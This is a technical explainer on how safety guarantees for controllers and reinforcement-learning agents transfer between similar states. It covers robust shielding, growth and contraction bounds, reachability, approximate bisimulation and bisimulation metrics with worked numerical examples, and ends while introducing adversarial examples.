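Errors in a model's probabilities can add up over many steps. If the model is wrong by at most η about the probability of any set of next states, its estimate of the risk over T steps can be wrong by up to T·η. Suppose a robot must take ten steps along a ledge, and the model estimates a 1% chance of slipping off at each step. The estimated total risk is 9.6%, which is within a limit of 12%. If the true chance per step is 2%, the total risk is 18%, and a shield that uses the model allows a route that breaks the limit.

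*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimated probability with a range. The shield then uses the worst-case probabilities within these ranges. If the true probabilities all lie within these ranges, the real risk is within the limit.

The ranges come from sampled moves. If a robot slipped once in 100 trials, the 95% range for its chance of slipping extends to about 5.4%. The worst-case chance of slipping at least once in ten steps is then 43%, so the shield forbids the route. If it slipped 100 times in 10,000 trials, the range ends at about 1.2%, the worst case is just under 12%, and the shield allows the route. The best estimate is 1% in both cases. With this method, a lack of data reduces the agent's reward but not its safety.

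A mistake can still happen if some true probability lies outside its range, and the chances of this add up over all the probabilities in the model. To be 95% sure of 1,000 ranges at once, each must hold with 99.995% confidence, which makes them wider. Samples also can't prove that a move is impossible. Even if the robot never slipped in a million trials, the chance of slipping might be one in a billion. The engineers must therefore know in advance either which moves are possible or a minimum probability for every possible move.

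In tests on three kinds of simulated task, shields built from ranges met the required level of safety, while shields built from best estimates often missed it with small or moderate sample sizes. In one version of Pacman, though, the ranges from small samples were so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, which is too few to detect a small excess risk, so the main support for the method is the proof.

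The proof also covers grouped states if all states in a group have the same safety label and the same available actions, and each action has the same set of possible probabilities of leading to each of the other groups. When every probability is known exactly, this condition is probabilistic bisimulation, and two patches of floor where the robot slips 1% and 2% of the time can't be grouped. Engineers can still group the patches by giving both a range of 1% to 2%, but the shield then has to plan for 2% on both.

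## Do states that are close now stay close later?

The certified radius h/L covers only a single moment. To extend a guarantee over time, engineers need to know how the distance between two states changes as both systems move.

### How fast a gap can grow

Suppose the state changes at the rate ds/dt = f(s), where f includes the effect of whatever controller is running. In this section, L is the Lipschitz constant of f, and L_h is that of the safety function h. If two systems are a distance g apart, their rates of change differ by at most L·g, so the gap grows by at most L·g per second. As with compound interest, growth in proportion to size is exponential:

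d(s(t), s'(t)) ≤ e^(Lt)·d(s(0), s'(0)).

Grönwall's inequality limits how fast the gap between two states can grow under the same dynamics. If the dynamics have a Lipschitz constant of L = 1 per second, the gap can grow by a factor of up to 148 in five seconds, so states that start 1 cm apart may end up about 1.5 m apart.

Combining this with the basic step shows that if h stays at or above m during a run of T seconds from s, then every starting state within m/(L_h·e^(LT)) of s is also safe for T seconds. With m = 1 and L_h = 2 per metre, the certified radius shrinks from 500 mm at T = 0 to 3.4 mm at T = 5 seconds.

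The growth bound is exact for ds/dt = s. But ds/dt = −s has the same L, because a Lipschitz constant measures only the size of a difference and not its direction. There, all gaps shrink by a factor of e^(−t), and 1 cm becomes about 0.07 mm after five seconds. Fan and Mitra (2015), in *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation*, point out that the bound grows exponentially even for some systems whose trajectories converge. Their algorithm uses L only for a rough first estimate:

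1. **Simulate.** The algorithm covers the starting states with balls and simulates a run from the centre of each.
2. **Find local rates.** For each short time interval, it uses L to enclose the region that runs from the ball could enter. It then bounds the fastest rate at which neighbouring runs in that region can separate. The rate is negative if they converge.
3. **Widen the run.** It widens the simulated run by the resulting bound. If the widened run misses the unsafe states, the whole ball is safe. If the simulation itself certainly enters them, the system is unsafe. Otherwise, the algorithm splits the ball into smaller ones and starts again.

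Suppose neighbouring runs separate exponentially at a rate of 1 per second for two seconds, then converge at the same rate for three. A gap of 1 cm grows to at most 7.4 cm and ends at no more than 3.7 mm, whereas the bound from L alone is 1.5 m. When the algorithm answers "safe", it is always correct, and it is certain to give that answer if the reachable set stays some positive distance away from every unsafe state.

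### Contraction

Whether a gap shrinks can depend on how we measure it. Suppose the tip of a robot arm is p centimetres from its target and the base is q centimetres off, with

dp/dt = −p + 4q and dq/dt = −q.

The tip error p and the base error q both die out, but an error at the base also pushes the tip away. The gaps between two such arms obey the same equations. If two arms start with the same p but their values of q differ by 1 cm, the gap between their tips grows to about 1.5 cm over the first second and then shrinks.

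Measured by the weighted distance √(Δp² + 16Δq²), the gap shrinks from the start at an exponential rate of at least 0.5 per second. This distance is never smaller than the ordinary one and at most four times as large, so the ordinary gap is at most 4e^(−0.5t) times its starting size. The table shows what different methods guarantee for two arms that start 1 cm apart.

| Basis of the bound | Growth rate per second | Largest gap after 5 seconds |
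|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant of f | 4.24 | 16,000 km |
| Fastest separation, ordinary distance | 1 | 1.5 m |
| Fastest separation, weighted distance | −0.5 | 3.3 mm |
| Exact solution | – | 1.4 mm |

A system is *contracting* if there is a distance in which every small gap shrinks at some minimum rate α, wherever the system is. The distance may weight the coordinates differently in different places. Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, explain that this implies *incremental exponential stability*, which means that for any two trajectories

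d(s(t), s'(t)) ≤ C·e^(−αt)·d(s(0), s'(0)).

For the arm, C = 4 and α = 0.5. The converse also holds, so whenever all trajectories converge exponentially, some distance of this kind exists, though it is hard to find for most nonlinear systems.

In a contracting system, any two solutions approach each other, but they need not settle at a resting point as they would under ordinary stability. Tsukamoto and colleagues give the example dx/dt = −x + e^t, whose solutions approach each other while running off to infinity. Contraction therefore doesn't guarantee safety by itself, since two robots can converge while both roll over a ledge. But if engineers have already found one run to be safe, contraction lets them transfer that guarantee to other runs.

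Conversely, in another example, every trajectory approaches the origin exponentially, but two neighbouring states some distance from it can at first move apart. So a test showing that a robot always returns to its dock doesn't show that two robots stay close together on the way there.

Contraction also limits the effect of disturbances. Suppose gaps shrink exponentially at a rate of 1 per second, and gusts push one of two drones off course by up to 1 cm per second. Drones that start together then never get more than 1 cm apart. The same gusts can separate them by about 1.5 m in five seconds if gaps can instead grow at that rate.

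### The worst margin still to come

These bounds apply to a controller that the engineers have already chosen. With *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, they can work out whether any choice of controls would keep the system safe. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, define the value V(s) of a state as the worst future margin under the best control:

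V(s) = max over controls of the min over future times t of h(s(t)).

If V(s) is at least 0, some sequence of controls keeps the system safe. If it is negative, none does. The states with V ≥ 0 therefore form the largest possible safe set. When time advances in steps, V satisfies

V(s) = min{h(s), max over actions a of V(s_a)},

where s_a is the state that action a leads to.

Take a car that is x metres from a wall, moving towards it at v metres per second, and able to brake at 5 m/s². Its present margin h is x. The car needs v²/10 metres to stop, so

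V = x − v²/10.

At 20 m/s, the car needs 40 m to stop. From 41 m away it can stop with 1 m to spare, so V = 1. From 39 m away V = −1, and the car hits the wall at about 3 m/s even with full braking. The two states are only 2 m apart and both look far from the wall, but the car can avoid hitting it from only one of them.

If both cars brake fully, the gap between them stays at 2 m until the second one hits the wall, so this isn't because they move apart. Using the present margin h as the safety function would be a mistake. With h = 41 and L_h = 1, the first car's certified radius would be 41 m, which covers the second car. Using V instead gives a radius of 1 m, which is too small to reach the second car.

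V can also be used to compare position with speed. Going 1 m/s faster adds 4.1 m to the stopping distance at 20 m/s but only 1.1 m at 5 m/s, so no fixed weighting fits both speeds exactly. For speeds up to 20 m/s, V has a Lipschitz constant of 1 under the distance Δx + 4Δv, though this distance is stricter than necessary for slow cars.

Wang and colleagues compute V for a simulated vehicle on a race track. The vehicle's state consists of two position coordinates, heading, speed and turning rate. As speed rises, the safe region shrinks inwards from the edges of the track, because a faster vehicle needs more room to stop or turn.

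Engineers can also include disturbances by treating them as an opponent. In *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026), V is the worst margin when the controller acts as well as it can against the most harmful disturbance. If the road may be wet and the brakes can be relied on for only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m to stop, so both 39 m and 41 m are too close.

The growth bound gives V a Lipschitz constant. If two systems receive the same controls for T seconds, their margins differ by at most L_h·e^(LT) times the initial distance, so their best worst-case margins over T seconds also differ by at most that much. This constant may be far too large, as with the arm, but it is finite for any fixed T.

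Standard software computes V on a grid, which is practical only when the state has few dimensions. For larger systems, engineers often prove safety for a simpler model and then transfer the result.

### How close must a simpler model stay?

An exact abstraction must match the real system move for move. Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, relax this requirement by allowing an error of ε in the *outputs*, which are the quantities that matter for safety, such as position. An *approximate bisimulation* links states of two systems so that:

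- the outputs of linked states are at most ε apart;
- for every move of either system, the other has a matching move, and the two moves lead to linked states again.

If the systems start in linked states, their outputs can therefore stay within ε of each other forever. Engineers can check the simpler model against an unsafe set enlarged by ε. If the model stays out of the enlarged set, the real system stays out of the original one. *Approximate Bisimulation and Discretization of Hybrid CSP* (2016) proves the same result for a language for describing systems with both continuous motion and discrete events.

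For safety, it is enough that the model can follow the real system, as in an exact simulation relation. An *approximate simulation* allows an error of ε.

Checking every pair of moves in a continuous system would be impractical, so engineers look for a *simulation function* W(s, s'), where s is a state of the real system and s' is a state of the model. W must be at least as large as the gap between the two outputs, and for every move of the real system, the model must have a move that keeps W from growing. If W starts at or below ε, the outputs stay within ε of each other when the model makes these moves. For a *bisimulation function*, the real system must also be able to match the model's moves in the same way.

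As a small example, suppose a robot carries a camera on a mast. The robot is at position p, and the camera is at p + w, where the sway w is at most 3 cm and gradually dies out. The simpler model leaves out the mast and puts the camera at p'. We can choose

W = |p − p'| + |w|.

The camera positions in the two systems are p + w and p', which differ by at most W. If both systems move the same way, p − p' doesn't change and |w| shrinks, so W never grows. If p = p' at the start, ε is 3 cm. A route that keeps the model more than 3 cm from every obstacle is therefore safe for the real camera.

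Here both systems move in the same way, and driving doesn't make the mast sway again. Girard (2007), in *A Composition Theorem for Bisimulation Functions*, allows two copies of a system to receive different inputs u and u'. The function W must then satisfy

dW/dt ≤ −λW + γ·|u − u'|,

where λ is the rate at which gaps die out and γ measures how strongly a difference in inputs creates new ones. The gap at time t is at most

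e^(−λt)·W(0) + (γ/λ)·(largest difference between the inputs).

If λ = γ = 1, W starts at 1 cm and the inputs differ by at most 2 cm per second, the gap never exceeds 3 cm.

Girard also shows when such bounds for two parts of a system give a bound for the whole system. If two robots steer by each other's position, an error in one causes an error in the other, which then affects the first. A bisimulation function for the pair exists if γ₁γ₂ < λ₁λ₂, which means that errors die out faster than the robots pass them back and forth. A pair of robots may fail this condition even if each robot is well behaved alone.

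Girard and Pappas tested the idea on a simulated system with 100 dimensions, six of them unstable. Their first model kept only the six unstable dimensions. Its error bound was so large that the enlarged unsafe set overlapped the model's reachable set, so they could draw no conclusion. They then used a ten-dimensional model, which had a smaller error, and proved that the original system was safe. That took about 4 seconds, whereas computing the reachable set of the full system took 51 seconds. The six-dimensional model could have been enough for a system whose reachable set was farther from the unsafe set.

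### From a reduced model to the full machine

Control engineers call a simpler model with fewer dimensions a *reduced-order model*. They design a controller for the reduced model and use an *interface function* to translate its commands for the full system, as the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes. *From Noisy Data to Hierarchical Control* (2026) constructs reduced models and simulation functions from noisy measurements when no exact model of the full system is available.

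Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues (2026), in *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems*, transfer a *control barrier function*. This is a safety function h for which some available action always keeps h from falling too fast, with the permitted rate of fall reaching zero at h = 0. Let h₁ be such a function for the reduced model, and let Π(s) be the model state that best matches the full state s. The safety function for the full system is

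h₂(s) = h₁(Π(s)) − φ(W(Π(s), s)),

where φ turns the remaining mismatch into a safety margin. If φ is proportional to W, the mismatch must die out at least as fast as h₁ may fall. Otherwise the system could reach the boundary while the model is still a poor guide.

The test used a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, flying among spherical obstacles. The reduced model was a point that can accelerate in any direction. The original route would have hit obstacles, but with the transferred safety function, the drone avoided them all. The run provides little evidence about the margin φ because the best-matching model state copies the drone's position and velocity, so W and φ are always zero.

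The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that the condition on h₁ holds for every action, while a control barrier function guarantees only that at least one action satisfies it. The full system must be able to carry out that action. For example, if a level quadrotor is flying towards an obstacle at its own height, the point model can brake at once, but the quadrotor has to tilt first because its rotors push it only upwards while it is level.

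Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, deal with this delay directly. They train a policy on a model in which the drone takes on any commanded tilt immediately. On the full system, a second controller turns the drone towards the commanded tilt. If the policy has at most a probability δ of leaving the safe set in the model, the full system stays safe for the whole run with probability at least

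1 − δ − L_P·(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α).

Here e₀ is the initial tilt error, and α is the share of the error that remains after each step. D is the total change in the commanded tilt over the run, and β is the share of each change that becomes new error. L_P is a Lipschitz constant that limits how much the probabilities of the next positions and velocities can change per unit of tilt.

Suppose δ = 2.5%, L_P = 0.05 per radian, e₀ = 0, β = 0.5 and D = 1 radian. If half of the error remains after each step, the guarantee is 92.5%. If 90% remains, it falls to 72.5%. Long runs can weaken the guarantee further because D is the total change in the command over the run. With half of the error remaining, a policy that changes its command by 0.1 radians at each of 200 steps has a D of 20 radians, and the guarantee falls below zero.

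Rabiei and colleagues tried many settings of the second controller, with 100 starting states for each. The drone had to reach a target on the edge of the safe region without crossing the edge. It left the region only with slow, weakly damped controllers, which also had the largest tilt errors. The other settings had no failures, though a setting with no failures in 100 runs could still have a failure rate of about 3%.

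These results support the link between tracking and safety, but they don't test the bound, because L_P is infinite for the simulated drone. The drone's equations contain no randomness, so two slightly different tilts always lead to two different next states, and the chance of reaching a given next state jumps between 0 and 100%. With enough random wind, L_P would be finite.

An error bound can also fail because it leaves out randomness. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) describes a pendulum controller that met its specification in a mathematical model but failed in a more realistic simulator with random effects. The bound used to design the controller treated the gap between the model and the simulator as deterministic. The remedy was to estimate a new bound that included the randomness and redesign the controller.

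### Impacts, switches and instabilities

The growth bound requires f to have a finite Lipschitz constant, and an impact breaks this condition. Suppose two balls roll at 1 m/s towards a sharp post, one 1 mm to the left of its centre line and the other 1 mm to the right. If the post deflects them sideways in opposite directions at the same speed, they are about 2 m apart a second later. They would still end up about 2 m apart if they started a thousand times closer together.

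Impacts can also make similar runs look different. Suppose two balls fall at 3 m/s, one a centimetre below the other. The lower ball bounces about 3 milliseconds earlier, and until the upper ball lands, their velocities differ by up to 6 m/s. If the distance between states includes velocity, it jumps during this time, even though the balls follow nearly the same path. Comparing the balls at slightly different times, so that their bounces line up, avoids the problem.

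Switches in a controller can have a similar effect. If a robot passes an obstacle on the left when it is left of centre and on the right otherwise, two robots that start close together on opposite sides of centre will separate. Both may be safe, but the safety of one is no longer evidence about the other. The basic theorem of contraction requires a smooth f, but *Switching control for incremental stabilization of nonlinear systems via contraction theory* (2015) extends the theory to systems whose equations change at a boundary.

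Even switching between two contracting modes may not keep states close if each mode contracts in a different distance. Suppose both have C = 4 and α = 0.5, as the arm does. If the controller switches every five seconds, the bound on the gap shrinks to a third with each switch. If it switches every second, the bound more than doubles with each switch, because the factor of 4 applies again every time. Finding one distance in which both modes contract removes this factor.

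Instability can drive close states apart even when f is smooth. Suppose a ball near the top of a ridge drifts away at a speed proportional to its distance from the top, so that at 10 cm it drifts at 10 cm per second. A controller can push it back at up to 10 cm per second, and the ball is unsafe beyond 1 m. From 10 cm, the controller can hold the ball in place forever, so V is 90 cm. From 10.1 cm, the controller can't hold it, and the ball passes 1 m after about seven seconds.

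The braking car's V falls gradually through zero, so a small value is a warning. The ball's V drops from 90 cm to below zero within a millimetre. Wang and colleagues note that V can jump like this when the time horizon is infinite, and that giving less weight to the distant future can make it continuous. A finite horizon also removes the jump but can hide the danger. Over five seconds, the ball that starts at 10.1 cm still has a worst margin of 75 cm, even though no controller can save it.

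## Can similarity be defined by consequences?

The braking cars 39 and 41 metres from the wall were close together, but only one could stop in time. Engineers can distinguish such states by comparing what happens after each one. Exact bisimulation does this, but it only classifies two states as equivalent or not. A *bisimulation metric* measures how much they differ, and is small when two states give similar rewards now and lead to similar states later.

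### A distance defined in terms of itself

Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2004, define such a distance for an agent with finitely many states and actions. The agent receives a reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1 for taking action a in state s. A *discount factor* γ below 1 makes later rewards count less, so that a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as one now. With the weights that the paper calls natural, the distance is

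d(s, s') = max over actions a of [(1 − γ)·|r(s, a) − r(s', a)| + γ·W].

- **The reward term** is the difference in immediate reward.
- **The Wasserstein term** W compares where the action leads. It is the lowest cost of turning one set of next-state probabilities into the other, if moving a probability p from state u to state u' costs p·d(u, u').

The definition is circular, because W depends on d. To solve it, a computer starts with all distances at 0 and applies the formula repeatedly. Each round accounts for differences one step further ahead, and after n rounds the distances are too small by at most γⁿ.

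Suppose a robot is about to cross a bridge to its dock. It reaches the dock with 99% probability if the bridge is dry and 95% if it is wet, and otherwise it falls off. There is only one action, γ is 0.9, and the robot receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends at the dock and 0 elsewhere. A docked or fallen robot stays where it is, so the distance d between those two states satisfies d = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9·d, which gives d = 1.

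The dry and wet bridges give the same immediate reward. Changing the dry bridge's 99% and 1% into the wet bridge's 95% and 5% means moving a probability of 0.04 from the dock to the fallen state, a distance of 1. The distance between the bridges is therefore 0.9 × 0.04 × 1 = 0.036, whereas the dry bridge is 0.891 from the fallen state.

### What a small distance guarantees

Let V*(s) be the highest expected total of discounted rewards from s. This differs from the V of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which was the worst future margin. Ferns and colleagues prove that

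|V*(s) − V*(s')| ≤ d(s, s') / (1 − γ).

V* therefore has a Lipschitz constant of L = 1/(1 − γ) under this distance. V* is 8.91 for one bridge and 8.55 for the other, and the difference of 0.36 is exactly the maximum the bound allows. The proof requires rewards between 0 and 1 and the true transition probabilities. If the engineers choose other weights for the two terms, the weights must sum to at most 1, and the weight on W must be at least γ. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends the metric to states of two different systems, such as a simulator and a real machine.

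Planning with groups of similar states weakens the bound. If every state in a group is within ε of a central one, the value computed for the group differs from the true value of any member by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 2 and the highest possible value is 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 200 and the highest possible value is only 100, so it rules out no possible error.

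### Hazards that the reward leaves out

The metric compares only rewards, so it may not reflect a danger that doesn't affect them. Suppose the robot earns rewards for taking photographs on the bridge but not for reaching the dock. The docked robot and the fallen one then both receive 0 forever. The distance d between them satisfies d = 0.9·d, so it is zero. A safety function that is positive for the docked robot and negative for the fallen one has no Lipschitz constant under this distance.

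A robot that breaks usually loses future rewards, so damage to the robot tends to increase the distance. Harm to others may not increase it, because a delivery robot that knocks over a cyclist and drives on may deliver its parcel just as quickly.

Discounting can hide a failure even when the reward reflects it. Suppose two robots receive a reward of 1 at every step, but one is certain to break down for good after 500 steps, which is 50 seconds at ten steps per second. With γ = 0.99, the distance between them is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of the largest possible distance. Losing a single reward of 1 right now gives a distance of 1%, so it counts for more than the breakdown.

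A higher γ gives the breakdown more weight but also raises the Lipschitz constant, 1/(1 − γ). For the breakdown to count for 90%, γ must be about 0.9998, which raises the constant from 100 to about 4,700.

### Measuring failure instead of reward

Engineers can replace the reward with a label that marks failure. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) uses such a distance for an agent that follows a fixed policy. The distance is 1 if only one of the two states has the failure label, and γ·W otherwise. The discounted probability of failure can differ between the two states by at most this distance (L = 1).

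As γ approaches 1, the discounted probability approaches the ordinary probability p(s) of ever failing from s. The basic step then becomes

p(s') ≤ p(s) + d(s, s').

The distance between the dry and wet bridges is now 0.04, the difference between a 1% and a 5% chance of falling, and a late failure counts as much as an early one.

Without discounting, however, the circular definition may no longer have a single solution. If a robot can rest forever at either of two docks, the equation for the distance between them is d = d, which every number satisfies. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) solves this by defining the distance as the total score in a game when both players play their best. In each round, a challenger picks one of the two states and an action there that might expose a difference. A matcher picks an action in the other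 state and pairs up the possible next states. The challenger scores the difference in rewards, and the game continues from the next pair. Under this definition, the distance between the two docks is 0.

Some distances are infinite in this game. If one dock gives a reward of 1 per step and the other 0.9, the challenger gains 0.1 every round, forever. A failure signal sent at most once per run avoids this, because the total score can then never exceed 2. Zurek and colleagues prove that their distances limit how much the best total reward can differ between two states, when that total is finite. If the only reward is −1 at the moment of failure, the distances therefore limit how much the lowest achievable probability of failure can differ.

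These distances can be stricter than necessary, though this doesn't invalidate a guarantee. If the robot is certain to fail after three steps from one state and after four from another, the two states are far apart because the failures happen at different times, even though the risk is the same.

A more serious problem is that computing the exact distance requires the probabilities of where every action leads from both states. Those probabilities are enough to compute the probability of failure directly, which takes less work because it requires one number per state instead of one per pair. The distance |h(s) − h(s')| is circular in the same way. The exact metric is therefore more useful for judging distances that are easier to compute than for certifying an unfamiliar state.

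### Which values does each distance protect?

In *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021) compare many distances by determining which functions have a Lipschitz constant under each. Let Q*(s, a) be the highest expected discounted reward after taking action a in state s, and let Q^π(s, a) be the expected discounted reward when the agent follows policy π after that action.

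| Distance | Two states are close when | What has a Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 between different states | never | every bounded function |
| Bisimulation metric | each action has similar consequences in both | Q* |
| Lax bisimulation metric | each action in one has a counterpart in the other | V*, but not Q* |
| On-policy bisimulation metric | one policy π has similar consequences in both | Q^π for that policy |
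| Largest difference in Q* | the best achievable values are similar | Q* |
| Largest difference in Q^π over all policies | every policy does about equally well | Q^π for every policy |
| Always 0 | always | constant functions only |

One distance is *coarser* than another if states that are close under the second are also close under the first. The distance that is always 1 is the finest. Exact bisimulation, treated as a distance of 0 or 1, is finer than the graded bisimulation metric. The lax bisimulation metric and the difference in Q* are coarser than the bisimulation metric. The distance that is always 0 is the coarsest.

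A coarser distance lets evidence apply to more situations, but it may bound differences in the wrong function. Suppose one robot has a ledge on its left and another has the same ledge on its right. Under the lax metric, the distance between these states can be zero, because steering left in one matches steering right in the other. The best achievable value is the same in both, but an agent that copied the safe action from one state to the other would drive off the ledge. The lax metric therefore can't support local generalization, the assumption that copying a mentor's action from a nearby state is almost as safe.

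Under the ordinary bisimulation metric, which compares the same action in both states, nearby states have similar optimal values. But a particular policy may brake in one and drive on in the other, with very different results. Requiring the policy to be continuous doesn't help if it always picks one action from a finite list, because on a connected space it would have to pick the same action everywhere, just as a continuous safe/unsafe label would have to be the same everywhere. To transfer a test of one controller, engineers need the on-policy version of the metric or the distance over all policies.

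Safety guarantees may not transfer when we group states whose values differ by up to some tolerance and treat each group as a single point, because two states in a group are at distance zero but may have different values. A shield avoids this error by planning for the worst state in each group.

Le Lan and colleagues also tested six distances on 100 randomly generated environments, each with 200 states and five actions. They hid the values of some states and estimated each one from the nearest state whose value was known. For V*, the lax metric was far more accurate than the difference in Q*. For Q*, the lax metric failed to generalize, while the difference in Q* did especially well. The bisimulation metric performed poorly overall because it keeps states apart if any sequence of actions can distinguish them. But these results are average errors, and keeping states apart in this way limits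 where a safety guarantee transfers without making it unsafe.

### Learning the distance from data

Computing the bisimulation metric for ten times as many states takes over 100,000 times as long, by the estimate that Le Lan and colleagues give. For camera images, researchers therefore train an encoder so that distances between embeddings approximate it. Three methods from 2019 to 2021 are widely used:

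- **DeepMDP** trains an encoder together with a world model that predicts the reward and the next embedding. If these predictions are accurate, the distance between embeddings limits the bisimulation distance.
- **Deep bisimulation for control** trains the distance itself. For pairs of observations, it adjusts the encoder until the distance between the two embeddings matches the difference in rewards plus γ times the Wasserstein distance between the predicted next embeddings.
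- **MICo** replaces the Wasserstein term with the average distance between next states drawn independently from each side, which is much cheaper to estimate.

MICo can put a state at a positive distance from itself, so *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) classes it as a *diffuse metric*. In the original example, two independent runs from the dry bridge end differently 1.98% of the time, so the dry bridge is about 0.018 away from itself. The exact value is never larger than MICo's, so MICo is cautious in that it can overstate a distance but not understate it.

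Training can undermine the guarantee, though. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) describes the usual objective, which is to minimize the average squared gap between the embedding distance and the bisimulation distance. This average can be small even when a few pairs of states have embeddings that are far too close together, and one such pair is enough for an unsafe state to be certified as safe.

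*Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) derives a bound that accounts for learning errors, but it uses the largest error over all states. Suppose the only error is in the world model and is at most 0.001 on a scale where the largest distance is 1. The bound then allows the value of a group of states to be wrong by up to 1.8 when γ = 0.9 and the maximum value is 10, and by up to 1,980 when γ = 0.99 and the maximum value is 100.

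### Collapse and explosion

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also show that the embeddings can *collapse*, putting all states in nearly the same place. On-policy distances can't exceed a fixed multiple of the largest difference in reward under the current policy, so if an agent has received the same reward everywhere so far, the correct on-policy distance between any two states is zero, whatever the environment is like.

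With deterministic transitions and the weights used above, the average distance between two states equals the average difference in their rewards. If the agent receives a reward of 1 on one step in a thousand and 0 otherwise, the average distance is about 0.002. Likewise, the better an agent avoids failure during training, the less a failure signal varies, and the closer together an encoder trained on that signal will place all states.

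The opposite problem is *explosion*. The encoder's target depends on the world model's predictions, so if the predicted next embeddings are further apart than the current ones, each update can push the embeddings further out, without limit. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prevent this by keeping all embeddings and predictions inside a ball whose size follows from the range of rewards.

They tested this on a simulated cart that balances a pole, with rewards only when the pole's angle was within 1% of the usual range. Under deep bisimulation for control, the embeddings exploded in size and the agent failed. With the limit on embedding size, the agent achieved the highest possible score. When they added random numbers to the observations, a standard algorithm with no metric also failed, while a version of their method with extra rewards still succeeded.

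The agent gets the extra rewards for reaching states that its world model predicted badly, which counteracts collapse. A second network must also infer which action the agent took from two successive embeddings. This preserves information about what the agent can control, but allows the encoder to discard information about what it can't, such as a child running towards a robot. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong themselves warn that discarding information that seems irrelevant to the task could lead to unsafe decisions in new situations.

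Later work has changed both the target and the way embeddings are compared, but neither change adds a failure signal. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the usual on-policy definition can't represent some cases, and adapts the weights of its two terms during training. *PAMD* (2026) replaces the fixed formula for comparing embeddings with a partly learned one.

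### A learned model with checkable bounds

Delgrange and colleagues come closer to a safety guarantee. They start with a trained neural network policy and train an encoder that turns each continuous state into a short string of bits. They also train a world model and a simpler policy that use these strings. The world model is small enough for standard verification software to compute the probability of failure. They reserve some bits for labels such as "failure", so a failed state never shares a string with one that hasn't failed. However, a state that is about to fail can still share a string with one that isn't.

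The guarantee depends on the *transition loss* η, which is the average error in the model's probabilities for the next embedding. The average covers the states that the simpler policy visits in the real environment. The discounted probability of failure in the model then differs from the real one, again on average over those states, by at most

γη / (1 − γ).

Engineers can check this without knowing the environment's true probabilities. According to the paper's formula, about 33,000 steps of experience are enough to estimate an upper bound on η to within 0.01 with 99.5% confidence.

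For two particular states s and s' with the same embedding, the difference in the discounted probability of failure is at most

(γη / (1 − γ)) · (1/ξ(s) + 1/ξ(s')),

where ξ is the share of time that the policy spends in a state. If it spends a thousandth of its time in each, the bound is 2,000 times larger than the average one. The guarantee is therefore weakest for rare states, which may well include the dangerous ones.

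In the 2021 experiments, the estimated transition loss mostly ended up between 0.2 and 0.6. A follow-up, *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023), trains the encoder directly on the quantities in the bound and needs up to ten times less training. The table gives its results for five simulated control tasks at γ = 0.99. The last column follows from the formula above.

| Task | Discounted probability of failure in the model | Transition loss η | Bound on the average error |
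|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 3.2% | 0.40 | 40 |
| MountainCar | 0% | 0.38 | 38 |
| Acrobot | 0.2% | 0.65 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 7.0% | 0.13 | 13 |
| Pendulum | 3.5% | 0.54 | 53 |

Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so none of these bounds limits the real risk. Limiting the average error to 5 percentage points would require a transition loss of about 0.0005, which is 1/260 of the best result. The true loss may be lower than the estimate, because the estimation method also counts randomness in the model as error. The failure probabilities are also discounted, so they understate the risk of failing late in a run.

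The bounds hold only for the policy that collected the data, because a different policy may visit other states. *Deep SPI* (2025) extends a similar bound on total reward to a new policy, if that policy makes no action more than 1/γ times as likely as the old policy did. At γ = 0.99, the new policy may take an action at most 50.5% of the time if the old policy took it half the time, and it may not take any action that the old policy never took.

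## What do adversarial examples show about distances between inputs?

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed very slightly so that a neural network's output changes greatly. Many machines get their safety estimates from a network that processes camera images. If a change too small to see can turn the estimate from unsafe to safe, any Lipschitz constant L for the estimate is too large to be useful.

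### The discovery and the defences since

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples". It showed that changes people couldn't see could switch a classifier's answer arbitrarily. The researchers had expected such tiny changes to have no effect on the answer, since they don't alter what a photograph shows. Many of the changed images also fooled networks with a different number of layers or different training data, so the problem wasn't specific to one network. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), a network got 89.4% of the changed inputs wrong with an average confidence of 97.6%, so its confidence couldn't be used to detect the errors.

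The most widely studied defence is *adversarial training*. During training, a program searches for the most harmful small change to each image, and the network learns to classify the changed images correctly. Tests usually limit how much each number in the image may change. A colour image has three numbers per pixel. If these are scaled from 0 to 1, a limit of 8/255 lets each number change by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

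The table shows how often networks classify images correctly, both when the images are unchanged and under a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack. The figures for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. ImageNet has larger photographs and 1,000 categories. Its figure is for AdvXL, which Wang, Li and colleagues trained on about a billion images in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024).

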